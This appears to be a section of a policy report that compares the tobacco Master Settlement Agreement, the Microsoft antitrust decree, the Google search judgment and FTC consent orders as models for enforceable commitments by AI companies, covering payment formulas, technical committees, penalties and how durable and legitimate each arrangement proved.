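The agreement gave smaller companies a financial reason to join early. A company that signed within 60 days owed yearly payments only on any market share above its 1998 level or 125% of its 1997 level, whichever was higher. By October 2018, more than 50 manufacturers were members, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019).

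The agreement included a model state law for companies that still refused to join. Under this escrow statute, any manufacturer selling cigarettes in the state must either join the agreement or put money into an escrow account for every cigarette sold. Because the duty comes from the statute, it binds companies that never signed the agreement. From 2007 the rate was $0.0188482 per cigarette before adjustment for inflation, or about 38 cents for a pack of 20. The company earns interest on the money and gets the principal back after 25 years, unless the state has won a claim against the company by then. A company that knowingly fails to pay can owe a penalty of up to three times the missing amount, and after a second knowing violation it can be banned from selling in the state for up to two years. State legislatures passed these laws quickly, and the Alaska Legislature's bill files from 1999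 and 2000 describe one such measure as implementing a provision of the agreement.

The first version of the law had a flaw that let a company reclaim any deposit above the state's percentage share of what the company would have paid nationally as a member. Suppose a company sold 100 million cigarettes, all in a state entitled to 2% of the national payments. It would deposit about $1.88 million. If it would have owed about the same amount as a member, the state's share would be under $38,000, and the company could take back nearly all of its deposit. Small manufacturers therefore concentrated their sales in a few states until most legislatures amended the law.

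States had a strong financial reason to pass and enforce the escrow statute. If companies outside the agreement take business from those inside it, the member companies can reduce their payments through the non-participating manufacturer adjustment. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute* calls the formula "somewhat complicated", which is fair, but the main steps are simple:

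1. Take the members' combined market share in 1997 and subtract 2 percentage points. If they had 99%, the result is 97%.
2. Subtract their combined share in the year before the payment. If that was 91%, the market share loss is 6 points.
3. Multiply the loss by three to get the percentage cut in the payments. Here it is 18%.

The loss is tripled only up to 16⅔ points, where the cut reaches 50%. Beyond that the cut grows more slowly. In this example a loss of 30 points would reduce payments by about 58%, and payments would reach zero only if the members lost the whole market. There is no cut if the members ship more cigarettes than they did in 1997, or if a firm of economists decides that the agreement was not a significant factor in their loss of market share.

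The next step is what gives the formula its force. A state escapes the cut if it had the escrow statute in effect all year and "diligently enforced" it. But the companies do not lose the money that the diligent states are spared, because the formula moves those states' portions of the cut onto the others. Suppose the payments due to all the states total $6 billion, so that an 18% cut is worth $1.08 billion. A state with a 2% share expects $120 million. The results depend on what it and the other states did:

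| Who enforced the escrow statute | Cut to this state's $120 million |
| --- | --- |
| This state did | None |
| No state did | $21.6 million |
| This state did not, but states with half of all shares did | $43.2 million |
| This state did not, but states with 90% of all shares did | $120 million, its whole payment |

In the last case the formula assigns the state a $216 million loss, which is more than it was due, so it loses its whole payment. A state that enforces the law poorly stands to lose more when other states enforce it well. A private contract thus gave every legislature a reason to regulate companies outside the contract, and Meta's 2026 settlement with the states contains a similar mechanism for reaching Meta's rivals.

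The formula has also led to long-running disputes over what counts as diligent enforcement, which the agreement sends to a panel of three retired federal judges for arbitration. The arbitrators did not rule on 2003 sales, with about $1.1 billion at stake, until September 2013. By then, many states had settled with the companies. The arbitrators found that six others had failed to enforce their statutes diligently, and some of those six went to court to reduce their losses.

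### Prices and smoking

The most immediate result was that the largest manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the signing. By comparison, the federal cigarette tax rose by 15 cents between 1998 and 2002, and state tax increases varied widely.

Teenage smoking fell sharply in the following years. In the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national survey of high school students, the share who had smoked in the past month was 36.4% in 1997, 21.9% in 2003 and 6.0% in 2019. The agreement does not account for all of the decline. The rate had begun to fall before most of the terms took effect, and federal and state tax increases, smoke-free laws and state education campaigns came in the same period. Much later, some teenagers switched to e-cigarettes. There is also no good comparison group, because the companies raised prices everywhere, including in the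 four states that had settled separately.

Levy and Meara, in a 2006 study in the *Journal of Health Economics*, tried to isolate the effect of the price rise. They used records of 9.6 million births between January 1996 and February 2000 to compare smoking during pregnancy before and after the 45-cent increase, allowing for the existing downward trend. Smoking fell much less than earlier research on cigarette prices had predicted. This does not show that the price rise failed among teenagers, because women who still smoke during pregnancy may be the most addicted. It does suggest that multiplying 45 cents by a standard estimate of how smoking responds to price is not a reliable way to measure the agreement's effect.

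The evidence for the foundation's Truth campaign is better. The campaign began in 2000 with television advertisements that attacked the industry's deceptions instead of lecturing teenagers about their health. Some areas saw far more of the advertisements than others, so Farrelly and colleagues, in a 2005 study in the *American Journal of Public Health*, compared local exposure with surveys of students in grades 8, 10 and 12 from 1997 to 2002, controlling for cigarette prices and other influences. Smoking among these students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The study attributes about 22% of that decline to the campaign, or roughly 1.6 percentage points and 300,000 fewer young smokers. Exposure was not random, and some of the researchers worked for the foundation, but smoking fell more among students with greater exposure, as one would expect if the campaign worked.

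The marketing limits had a more mixed record. Cigarette billboards disappeared. So did Joe Camel, but R.J. Reynolds had retired him in 1997, before the agreement. The companies' marketing spending rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, according to the Federal Trade Commission's annual figures, and most of the 2003 total went on price discounts. King and Siegel reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001 that spending on advertisements for cigarette brands popular with the young, in magazines with many young readers, was $58.5 million in 1998 and $59.6 million in 2000. The agreement allowed magazine advertising, so a state had to show that a company was using it to target minors. California did so, and in 2002 a judge found that R.J. Reynolds had broken the agreement and fined it $20 million. An appeals court upheld the finding but sent the fine back to be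 reconsidered, and the company settled for $17.25 million.

Federal judge Gladys Kessler took a harsher view in 2006, after a long trial in the Justice Department's separate racketeering case. She found that the companies began evading the agreement's restrictions almost as soon as they signed it, and that the agreement did not make further deception unlikely. Her injunction required them, among other things, to publish corrective statements about smoking, but the first did not appear until November 2017.

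### Where the money went

The agreement does not require states to spend the payments on health, although many of the officials who defended it presented it as a public health measure. It forbids the companies to support diverting the money to other purposes, but state legislatures may still divert it. The federal Government Accountability Office found that from 2000 to 2005 the states allocated about 30% of the money to health care, 23% to covering budget shortfalls and only 3.5% to tobacco control.

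Some states still spend little on tobacco prevention compared with what they receive from the settlement. A table by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids puts Alabama's 2025 settlement payment at $91.8 million and its state spending on tobacco prevention at $1.8 million, about 2% of that payment. Kentucky received $94.4 million in 2026 while its prevention funding lagged, according to lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* (2026). Nevada puts part of its money into college scholarships (Nevada Attorney General, *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement*, 2026), which are a proper use of the money but do not reduce smoking.

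Some states and counties did not want to wait for yearly payments, so they created special corporations that sold bonds, gave the proceeds to the government, and promised investors the tobacco money as it arrived. About $16 billion of the settlement money that states received from 2000 to 2005 came from these sales. The buyers took on the risk that Americans would smoke less than forecast. Alabama's payment, for example, fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. In June 2026 a corporation set up by Nassau County, New York, missed a payment of principal. Lerner (2026), in *Tobacco bonds see first default after Nassau County skips principal payment*, reported that the corporation's survival depends on restructuring its debt. Two weeks later, Lerner (2026), in *Uneasy investors ponder stressed tobacco bond market after default*, described tobacco bonds as among the year's worst performers in the market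 for state and local debt. The analyst Jeff Lipton (2026), in *Why tobacco bond investors must look beyond headline default risk*, expects further isolated failures but no general collapse.

Perpetual payments also gave the states a financial interest in the companies they were supposed to police. In 2003 an Illinois judge found that Philip Morris had deceived smokers about "light" cigarettes and ordered it to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment. More than 30 attorneys general, who had a legitimate duty to protect their states' budgets, sided with the company and asked the court to reduce the bond.

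### Challenges in court

Small manufacturers and wholesalers brought the main legal challenges. They argued under antitrust law that the agreement worked like a cartel, in which the large companies raised prices together, the escrow laws stopped outsiders from undercutting them, and the payment formula discouraged members from competing for a larger share. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted that the plaintiffs had described an antitrust violation. It ruled against them because companies are immune from antitrust liability when they petition the government, and it held that this immunity covers negotiating a settlement with state officials.

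In *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), the appeals court in New York let a similar case against that state's laws go forward. The state won at trial, and the same court affirmed the result in 2010. A California appeal, *Sanders v. Brown* (2007), also failed, because antitrust law generally does not apply to a state's acts as sovereign. The escrow laws therefore protected the arrangement from antitrust challenges, which the contract alone might not have done.

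The other main challenge was that 46 states had signed the agreement without the consent of Congress, which the Compact Clause of the Constitution, read literally, requires for any agreement between states. The Supreme Court had long applied the clause only to agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. Appeals courts followed that reading in *Star Scientific v. Beales* (2002) and *S&M Brands v. Caldwell* (2010). They upheld the agreement because, in their view, each state had only settled its own lawsuit and passed its own statute, which it could have done alone.

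Because the tobacco companies consented, the 1998 agreement could restrict their advertising more than a state could have on its own, which is the principle of *Local No. 93* applied to an industry. Massachusetts had tried to ban outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck the ban down in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001). The Court held that federal law preempted the ban for cigarettes and that the First Amendment barred it for cigars and smokeless tobacco. By then the companies had taken down their cigarette billboards across the whole state under the agreement.

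### The 2009 Act and the products the agreement missed

In June 2009, twelve years after the failed national deal, Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Act banned most flavoured cigarettes, though not menthol, and required companies to seek permission before selling new products or claiming that one was less harmful. In 2010 the FDA issued rules under the Act that overlap with the settlement, including bans on brand-name sponsorship and branded merchandise. These rules bind every manufacturer, with no need for escrow accounts. But the agency left out a restriction on outdoor advertising because of the First Amendment problem in *Lorillard*, so no federal rule bans cigarette billboards and their absence still depends on the settlement.

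The agreement worked poorly for new technology. It defines a cigarette as a product that contains nicotine and tobacco and is meant to be burned or heated. That covers the heated tobacco sticks some companies now sell, but not e-cigarettes, which heat a tobacco-free nicotine liquid. E-cigarette makers therefore owed no payments on them and did not have to follow the marketing limits. In a 2019 national survey, 27.5% of high school students had used an e-cigarette in the past month. The FDA had extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016, and the states had to bring new cases. In 2022 Juul Labs, then the best-known manufacturer, agreed to pay $438.5 million to more than 30 states and territories and to accept marketing limits much like those of 1998. A joint committee of the attorneys general still enforces the 1998 agreement and also handles vaping as a tobacco matter outside it, according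 to VermontBiz's *Vermont AG announces $22 million from ongoing settlement with tobacco manufacturers*.

Tobacco companies still make payments under the agreement, and the payments are still disputed. NAAG's *MSA Payment Information* lists records of payments up to 21 April 2026. Washington state has received about $3.8 billion so far, The Seattle Medium reports. On 2 November 2026, Maryland announced that a Baltimore court had stopped the companies from reducing the state's payments to cover whatever they might owe the city of Baltimore in a separate environmental lawsuit. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Secures First-in-the-Nation Ruling Protecting Maryland’s Tobacco Settlement Funds* calls the ruling the first of its kind.

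### How durable and how legitimate?

The agreement's payments and specific prohibitions have held up very well through changes of attorneys general in every state, mergers among the companies, a new federal statute and years of litigation. Much of this is due to the agreement's design. Courts in every state kept jurisdiction, the attorneys general had money and staff for enforcement, and states stood to lose income if they neglected the escrow laws. Those laws also protected the large companies from cheaper rivals. The broad ban on targeting the young held up less well, the foundation lost its main income after five years, and a new product fell outside the definition of a cigarette. An AI company's safety promise would probably be closer to the broad youth-targeting ban than to the specific billboard ban, unless its drafters were unusually precise, and it would face much faster technical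 change.

Its legitimacy is more uneven, because it had legal authority and public terms but largely failed to give those affected a hearing. Courts upheld the states' authority to make the agreement, and most of the attorneys general who signed it were elected. Judges entered the decrees, though they were reviewing a bargain that both sides wanted approved. The people who would pay for it had little say. The final terms became public on 16 November 1998 and the states signed a week later, which gave smokers and small manufacturers almost no time to object. State legislatures did vote on the escrow laws, but a state that refused risked losing much of its settlement money. If a state wrote its own version, a private firm of economists would decide whether it qualified, with no appeal.

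## Did the Microsoft antitrust decree work, and who has copied it?

The Microsoft consent decree of 2002 required the company to explain to its rivals how parts of its software worked, and only engineers could tell whether the explanation was good enough. This made compliance harder to check than under the tobacco agreement, which mostly told companies what to stop doing, and where anyone could spot a violation such as a forbidden billboard. Settling whether Microsoft's explanation was good enough took nearly nine years, far longer than planned.

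### From the complaint to the settlement

Microsoft had already accepted one antitrust decree. In 1994 it agreed not to make computer manufacturers take another product as a condition of getting Windows, but an exception let it develop "integrated products". Microsoft then required manufacturers to take its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95. The Department of Justice went back to court, and in June 1998 an appeals court held that the combination probably counted as an integrated product, so the exception removed much of the decree's force.

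By then the Department had started a larger case. On 18 May 1998 it sued Microsoft together with 19 states and the District of Columbia, according to a Department statement reproduced in CDRinfo's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expired*. The main claim was that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems by shutting out rival middleware, which is software that runs on top of an operating system and offers its own tools to programmers. The important examples were Netscape's browser and Sun's Java. If programmers wrote for Netscape instead of Windows, their programs could run on any computer that had Netscape, and customers would have less reason to buy Windows.

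Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft. His order of 7 June 2000, which Scoop's *Final Judgement* (2000) reprints, would have split the company into one business for Windows and another for its remaining software. In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main claim but vacated the break-up. Jackson had held no hearing on evidence about the remedy and had not explained how it would restore competition. He had also talked to journalists about the case while it was pending, so the appeals court sent it to a different judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly.

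The Justice Department, under a new administration, gave up on a break-up in September 2001. On 2 November it announced a settlement, in a press release carried by the US government's International Information Programs (2001). Nine states joined after small revisions, but nine others and the District of Columbia refused and asked the judge for a stricter remedy.

### Tunney Act review and the Massachusetts appeal

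Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 because it suspected that political influence had shaped some antitrust settlements. Under the Act, the Justice Department must publish a proposed decree with a statement of its likely effect on competition, take public comments for 60 days and answer them. A judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest.

An earlier ruling about Microsoft had limited how closely a judge could review a consent decree. In 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the first Microsoft decree because he thought it too narrow. The appeals court reversed him, holding that a judge may not reject a decree for failing to address claims the government never brought, and should defer considerably to the government's choice of remedy.

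The public sent more than 30,000 comments on the second decree, and they had some effect. The US Department of Justice filed its response and a revised text on 27 February 2002. The revision dropped a clause that could have made rivals license their own inventions to Microsoft in return for its technology. Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement that November, on condition that the court could also act on its own initiative to enforce it.

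Kollar-Kotelly decided the other states' case on the same day, after weeks of testimony. The settlement in effect set their remedy too, because she gave them a decree much like the one they had refused to sign. Their decree did go further in places. According to eWeek's *Judge Goes Easy on Microsoft*, she included server computing, although the liability trial had not dealt with it. Only Massachusetts pursued an appeal to the end, seeking, among other things, an order to remove the browser's code from Windows. In June 2004 the appeals court held that Kollar-Kotelly had acted within her discretion, and it also rejected a challenge by two trade associations to her approval of the settlement.

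Congress amended the Tunney Act that same month to require judges to consider a list of previously optional factors, including whether a decree's terms are ambiguous. Judges still very rarely reject a decree.

### What Microsoft had to do

The *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002) protected computer manufacturers first, because most people used whatever software came with their PC. Microsoft could not retaliate against a manufacturer for shipping rival middleware or a second operating system. It also had to offer the 20 largest manufacturers uniform Windows licences at published prices, so that it could not quietly punish one of them by charging it more.

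Manufacturers could put rival programs on the desktop and, in some cases, have them start automatically. They and their customers could also hide Microsoft's middleware and choose a rival product as the default. Microsoft only had to remove access to its own browser and could leave the code in place.

Microsoft also had to share two kinds of technical information. An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands through which one program uses the services of another. Microsoft had to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used to work with Windows, so that a rival browser could use the same ones. It also had to license its communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows PC communicates with a Microsoft server, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

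The governments hoped that licensing the protocols would help rival servers become a new platform for programmers, as Netscape might have been. When an office worker logs in, the PC sends the company's server a series of messages in an exact format. If the company wants to replace its Microsoft server with a cheaper one from a rival, the rival's engineers have to reproduce the Microsoft server's side of that exchange. Without a written specification, they can only record the traffic and guess how it works.

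The decree was tied to the personal computer, which it defined as a computer with an Intel-compatible processor, and it expressly left out handheld computers.

### The technical committee

A three-person technical committee monitored compliance. Microsoft chose one member, the governments chose another, and those two chose the third. All had to be experts in software design, and none could have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year unless both sides agreed. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* lists Harry Saal and Franklin Fite as the first nominees, in November 2002, followed by Edward Stritter in January 2003.

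Microsoft paid for the committee and any staff it hired, and gave it a permanent office on its Redmond campus. The members could read source code, copy documents and interview employees. Anyone could send them a complaint. The members would investigate it, meet Microsoft's compliance officer at least once and, if the complaint had merit, propose a fix. They reported to the governments every six months, and had to report any suspected breach at once.

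The committee had no power to order anything. The court could not admit the committee's findings as evidence for any purpose, and its members could not testify or comment publicly on their work. If Microsoft resisted, the governments would have to prove the breach again with their own evidence. These restrictions probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but they also meant that outsiders learned about the committee's work mainly from what the parties chose to put in court reports.

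The arrangement worked well for simple disputes. In 2005 Microsoft drafted a marketing deal that would have stopped makers of portable music players from distributing rival media software, but dropped it after a manufacturer complained. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's program for searching files on a PC, and Microsoft agreed to let users and manufacturers choose a different default. Neither dispute led to a contempt hearing.

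### Why the protocol documentation took so long

The duty to license protocols began in August 2002, nine months after the parties submitted their proposal. A year later, only a handful of companies had taken a licence. Microsoft simplified the terms and cut the price, which helped a little, but by then the committee had found a worse problem in the documentation. Because of its gaps and errors, an engineer could not reliably build a working product from it.

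One cause was that Microsoft had never needed such documents, because its own engineers could look at the source code or ask a colleague. Writing complete specifications for old and complicated software, years after other people had designed it, eventually took hundreds of staff.

The wording of the decree made this worse. For APIs, it required the level of detail that Microsoft customarily gave to outside programmers, but for protocols it required only that Microsoft "make available" the rules for use by others. It set no standard for how complete or accurate the protocol descriptions had to be, so the parties had to work one out as they went along. The committee's engineers tested the documents, partly by trying to build software from them, and logged each fault as a "technical documentation issue". More testing found more issues, so the number of open issues could rise even while the documents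 improved.

In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documents from scratch to a new design. That September the court extended the decree's protocol duties by two years, to November 2009, with an option for up to three more. A memorandum by the U.S. Department of Justice shows that a Microsoft executive, Robert Muglia, had to be available to update the judge in person until the project was finished. I think this was one of the better ideas in the case, because it let the judge question someone who could move engineers onto the work.

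The rest of the decree was due to expire in November 2007. A group of states led by California wanted five more years, while the Department thought no extension was needed. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly gave the states two years. The decree allowed an extension only for "willful and systematic violations", which nobody had proved, so she relied on the general rule for modifying decrees when circumstances change. She reasoned that the provisions were meant to work together, and that one of the most important had barely worked for five years. She added that the extension was not a punishment.

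Even the new deadline was too early, because the last of the rewritten documents was not due until 30 June 2009, which left the committee about four months to review it. The parties agreed on another 18 months, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) moved the decree's end to 12 May 2011. In a status report filed three weeks before that date, the U.S. Department of Justice said the committee and Microsoft were still working on known faults in the documents. The decree then expired on schedule, after eight and a half years instead of five.

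No American court fined Microsoft for the delay. In 2004 the European Commission had ordered it to disclose closely related server protocols, and in July 2006 the Commission fined it €280.5 million for failing to supply complete and accurate information. A second fine, of €899 million for charging too much for the information, followed in February 2008 (a court later reduced it to €860 million). A week before the second fine, Microsoft announced that it would publish some 30,000 pages of protocol documents free of charge. It is hard to say how much the American decree contributed to this, but the threat of fines in Europe must have helped.

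### Did the decree open the market?

The US Department of Justice thought the decree had worked. Its *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credited the case with changing the competitive landscape so that the market could operate "in a fair and open manner". *US anti-trust oversight of Microsoft ends Thursday* (2011) quotes the department as saying that Microsoft no longer dominated the industry as it had in 1998.

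But California and its allies had argued in court in 2007 that the decrees had made little difference, because Windows still ran on more than nine in ten PCs and Internet Explorer was still by far the most popular browser.

In *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007), the legal scholars William Page and Seldon Childers described the protocol duty as the most troublesome part of the decree and doubted that it would produce the competition its drafters wanted. Their 2009 article in the *Antitrust Law Journal* covers the problem of measuring compliance when nobody had defined what finished documentation would look like. They mainly criticize the remedy's design, and I find their criticism persuasive. Microsoft was slow, but the decree also didn't specify the standard it had to meet.

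In *The Microsoft Antitrust Cases* (2014), Andrew Gavil and Harry First defend the litigation as evidence that competition law can cope with a fast-moving industry, but they are much less satisfied with the remedies. By the time the decree could help, Netscape was no longer a serious threat to Windows, and no remedy restored the alternative platform for programmers that Microsoft had suppressed.

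Internet Explorer's share of web use fell from over 90% in 2004 to under half by the end of 2010, as users moved mostly to Firefox and Google's Chrome. It is hard to credit the decree for this, because users mostly downloaded those browsers themselves, while the decree worked mainly through what manufacturers installed. Programmers also found platforms that made Windows less important, first the web and later the smartphone, which the decree's definition of a computer did not cover.

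The best argument for the decree is that it kept Microsoft from harming Google as it had harmed Netscape. Google depended on Windows PCs to reach its users in those years, and it paid manufacturers to install its software. Without the decree, Microsoft could have charged those manufacturers more for Windows or made Google's products work badly. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and Microsoft also had private lawsuits and the European Commission to worry about. I suspect the ban on retaliation mattered more than all the documentation, though it cost far less to enforce.

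### The Google search judgment

Judge Amit Mehta has borrowed heavily from the Microsoft decree in the government's case against Google. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. It had paid Apple, Samsung and others for exclusive deals that made it the default search engine. He ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025 and signed the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December. Google did not agree to it, so it is an injunction after trial, not a consent decree.

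Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. He banned exclusive deals and limited default agreements to one year. Google must also share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results while they build their own. In the first year a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its US queries, and that limit then declines over five years.

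The suit was two years old when ChatGPT appeared, but the judgment covers generative AI. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta explained that chatbots had become a threat to ordinary search engines and that Google must not use its power in search to dominate chatbots too. When Google objected that AI products were outside the markets in the case, Mehta cited Kollar-Kotelly's ruling in the Microsoft litigation, where she had included server technology in the remedy.

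The two sides then fought over what an AI product is. The governments' definition would have covered anything that used generative AI, including features in Google Photos and Gmail. Google proposed narrow categories that might have missed future products. Mehta used the governments' wording but added a requirement from Google's that answering questions on a wide variety of topics be among the product's principal functions. His definition covers the Gemini app and whatever replaces it. Google cannot, for example, refuse to license its app store to a phone maker that won't install Gemini, or pay a phone maker to leave out ChatGPT. OpenAI can also seek Google's search data as a qualified competitor. These terms govern how Google distributes its AI products and don't require it to make the models safe.

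Mehta copied the technical committee too, with some changes:

| | Microsoft decree | Google search judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Three | Five |
| Regular reports to the governments | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six |
| Use of the committee's findings in court | Never | Allowed when the governments enforce the judgment |
| Retaliation against business partners | Banned | No general ban |
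| Planned term | Five years | Six years from February 2026 |
| Extension | Up to two years, for willful and systematic violations | The court may grant one |

The change on evidence fixes what was probably the worst flaw in the Microsoft committee. Another new term gives the governments up to four years after the judgment expires to sue over breaches that occurred before it expired, and lets them ask for at least four more years of compliance. But the judgment is weaker than the decree on retaliation, since a judge cannot impose a broad ban as easily as a company can agree to one. According to the edited ruling in Picker's *Antitrust* (2025), Mehta found the proposed bans on retaliation and circumvention too vague to enforce as a court order.

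Google may object in court to any recommendation by the committee on what the judgment means or requires. Both sides assured Mehta that they would bring him only the most important conflicts, but he wrote that he was "skeptical". He was right to doubt them, because by May 2026 they were disputing how much Google may see of what other companies tell the committee, in the US Department of Justice's 29-page *Joint Status Report* (2026). Later filings by the department deal with whether committee staff can testify and whether Google must cover their legal risks. Google has also complained that the governments want measures beyond the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

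An appeals court could still overturn the whole judgment. Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and search-results duties during the appeal. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reports that the company's opening brief of 22 May challenges both the finding of liability and the remedy. The governments have cross-appealed because they want the ban on default payments that Mehta refused. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes a brief in which the states argue that, without a ban, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with what it gained illegally.

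The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) lists the 2004 Massachusetts ruling among its main authorities and uses it to defend the AI terms. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the Department filed the brief on 21 October. Both sides have asked for a date as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

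Critics think courts learned the wrong lesson from the Microsoft case. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, in a separate case that Google had lost. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that two judges have now found Google guilty and left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The Microsoft case partly supports this complaint, because supervising the company's conduct took engineers years and a break-up might have needed less work. But when a judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000, an appeals court vacated the order within 13 months.

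### How the Microsoft decree scores

The decree's prohibitions held up well over time, but its most ambitious duty, producing documentation, went poorly. Microsoft mostly obeyed the rules about manufacturers and usually changed course when the committee or the governments objected. It took almost nine years to produce the documentation, which still had known faults at the end, and it paid no American penalty for that. The decree survived Bill Gates's withdrawal from day-to-day work at Microsoft in 2008 and a change of president in 2009. New technology was a bigger problem, because the decree was about PCs and the judge could extend its term but not make it apply to phones.

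The Microsoft decree was much more legitimate than the tobacco agreement. An appeals court had already upheld the main claim when the parties settled. The terms were public, thousands of people commented on them before they took effect, and the text changed as a result. Massachusetts got a full appeal. The officials who negotiated the deal answered to an elected president or, in most of the states, directly to voters. Its legitimacy was weaker in two ways. Judges owed the Justice Department deference under the Tunney Act, and the committee worked in secret, so the public couldn't check whether Microsoft was complying.

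## What do FTC consent orders require, and how well do they hold?

Federal Trade Commission orders normally last twenty years, four times the term first planned for Microsoft, and the agency can usually issue them without a judge. Since 2019, some orders have also required companies to destroy AI models. But the agency can also cancel its orders, and in December 2025 it cancelled a year-old order against an AI company.

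### From complaint to penalty

Most cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer on a point that matters. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition.

The FTC (2025) describes how it reaches a consent order. Investigations are normally private. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. A company that wants to settle signs a consent agreement and gives up its right to have a court review the order. The Commission then takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman, 2021) adds that commissioners who disagree with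 a settlement can publish a dissent, and that one such dissent later became agency policy.

An order about personal data usually forbids the company from repeating the deception and requires it to run a privacy or security programme. An outside assessor, whom the company hires and pays, checks the programme every two years. Orders normally last twenty years, out of agency habit rather than legal requirement. In *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, Villafranco (2026) reports his law firm's complaint that the FTC has not meaningfully revisited that term in decades.

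A company that breaks a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, but the government must ask a federal court to impose it. The maximum is $53,088, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It normally rises with inflation every January, but there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

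The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The statute treats each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation. If Larkspur, the invented developer, were under an FTC order to test its models and left one untested on the market for a year, the maximum penalty counted by day would be about $19.4 million. If it had also told a million customers that it had run the test, and the court counted each customer as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $53 billion. No court is likely to impose a penalty that large, but the threat gives the FTC a strong position in negotiations.

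A first offence often carries no fine, because Section 5 provides no civil penalty for one. Some other laws do, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from children under 13. The FTC used to win refunds for customers by going straight to federal court, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in April 2021. Dishman points out that companies therefore have little financial reason to fight a Section 5 case. They can sign a consent order, pay nothing and avoid years of legal bills and bad publicity. Once they sign, however, they can be fined for violating the order.

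Companies not bound by an order often follow it too. In a 2014 article, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements had become a "common law" of privacy. The agency rarely makes general rules about data, because rulemaking under Section 5 is slow and can involve hearings with cross-examination. But it publishes its complaints and orders and tries to treat similar cases alike, so lawyers can read past cases to learn which practices it challenges. Critics such as the legal scholar Justin Hurwitz dispute that this amounts to common law, and several object that the settlements are too vague to give companies fair notice.

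A federal appeals court accepted a similar objection in 2018. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had fought its data security case instead of settling, and the court threw out the FTC's order because it required a reasonable security programme without defining one. An order requiring Larkspur to make its models "reasonably safe" might fail for the same reason.

Other companies also face less legal risk from a settlement than from a decision after a trial. If the FTC wins a full trial inside the agency, it can seek penalties from any other company that knowingly engages in the same practice. A consent order doesn't give it that power. Other companies copy the terms of a consent order to avoid becoming the next target.

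### Facebook's two orders

In its first case against Facebook, in 2011, the FTC alleged, among other things, that apps used by a person's friends could collect information the person had restricted to "Friends Only". Facebook settled without a fine, and the order became final in August 2012. It prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy settings and required it to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than those settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and submit to outside assessments for twenty years.

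A similar problem soon led to a breach. In 2014 a researcher's personality quiz collected information about the roughly 270,000 people who installed it and about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people's data had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Newspapers revealed the scale of this in March 2018. Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, had reviewed the two years to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. PwC was checking whether Facebook followed its own privacy programme, which was a much easier test to pass than whether its users' information was safe.

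In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. The government accused it of deceiving users about what friends' apps could see, and of using phone numbers that people had supplied for account security to target advertising. The new order went further into the company's management than the first:

- An independent privacy committee of the board oversees the programme, and only a supermajority vote can remove its members.
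- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and designated compliance officers must personally certify compliance, and a false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties.
- The company must review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launching it.
- The FTC must approve the outside assessor.

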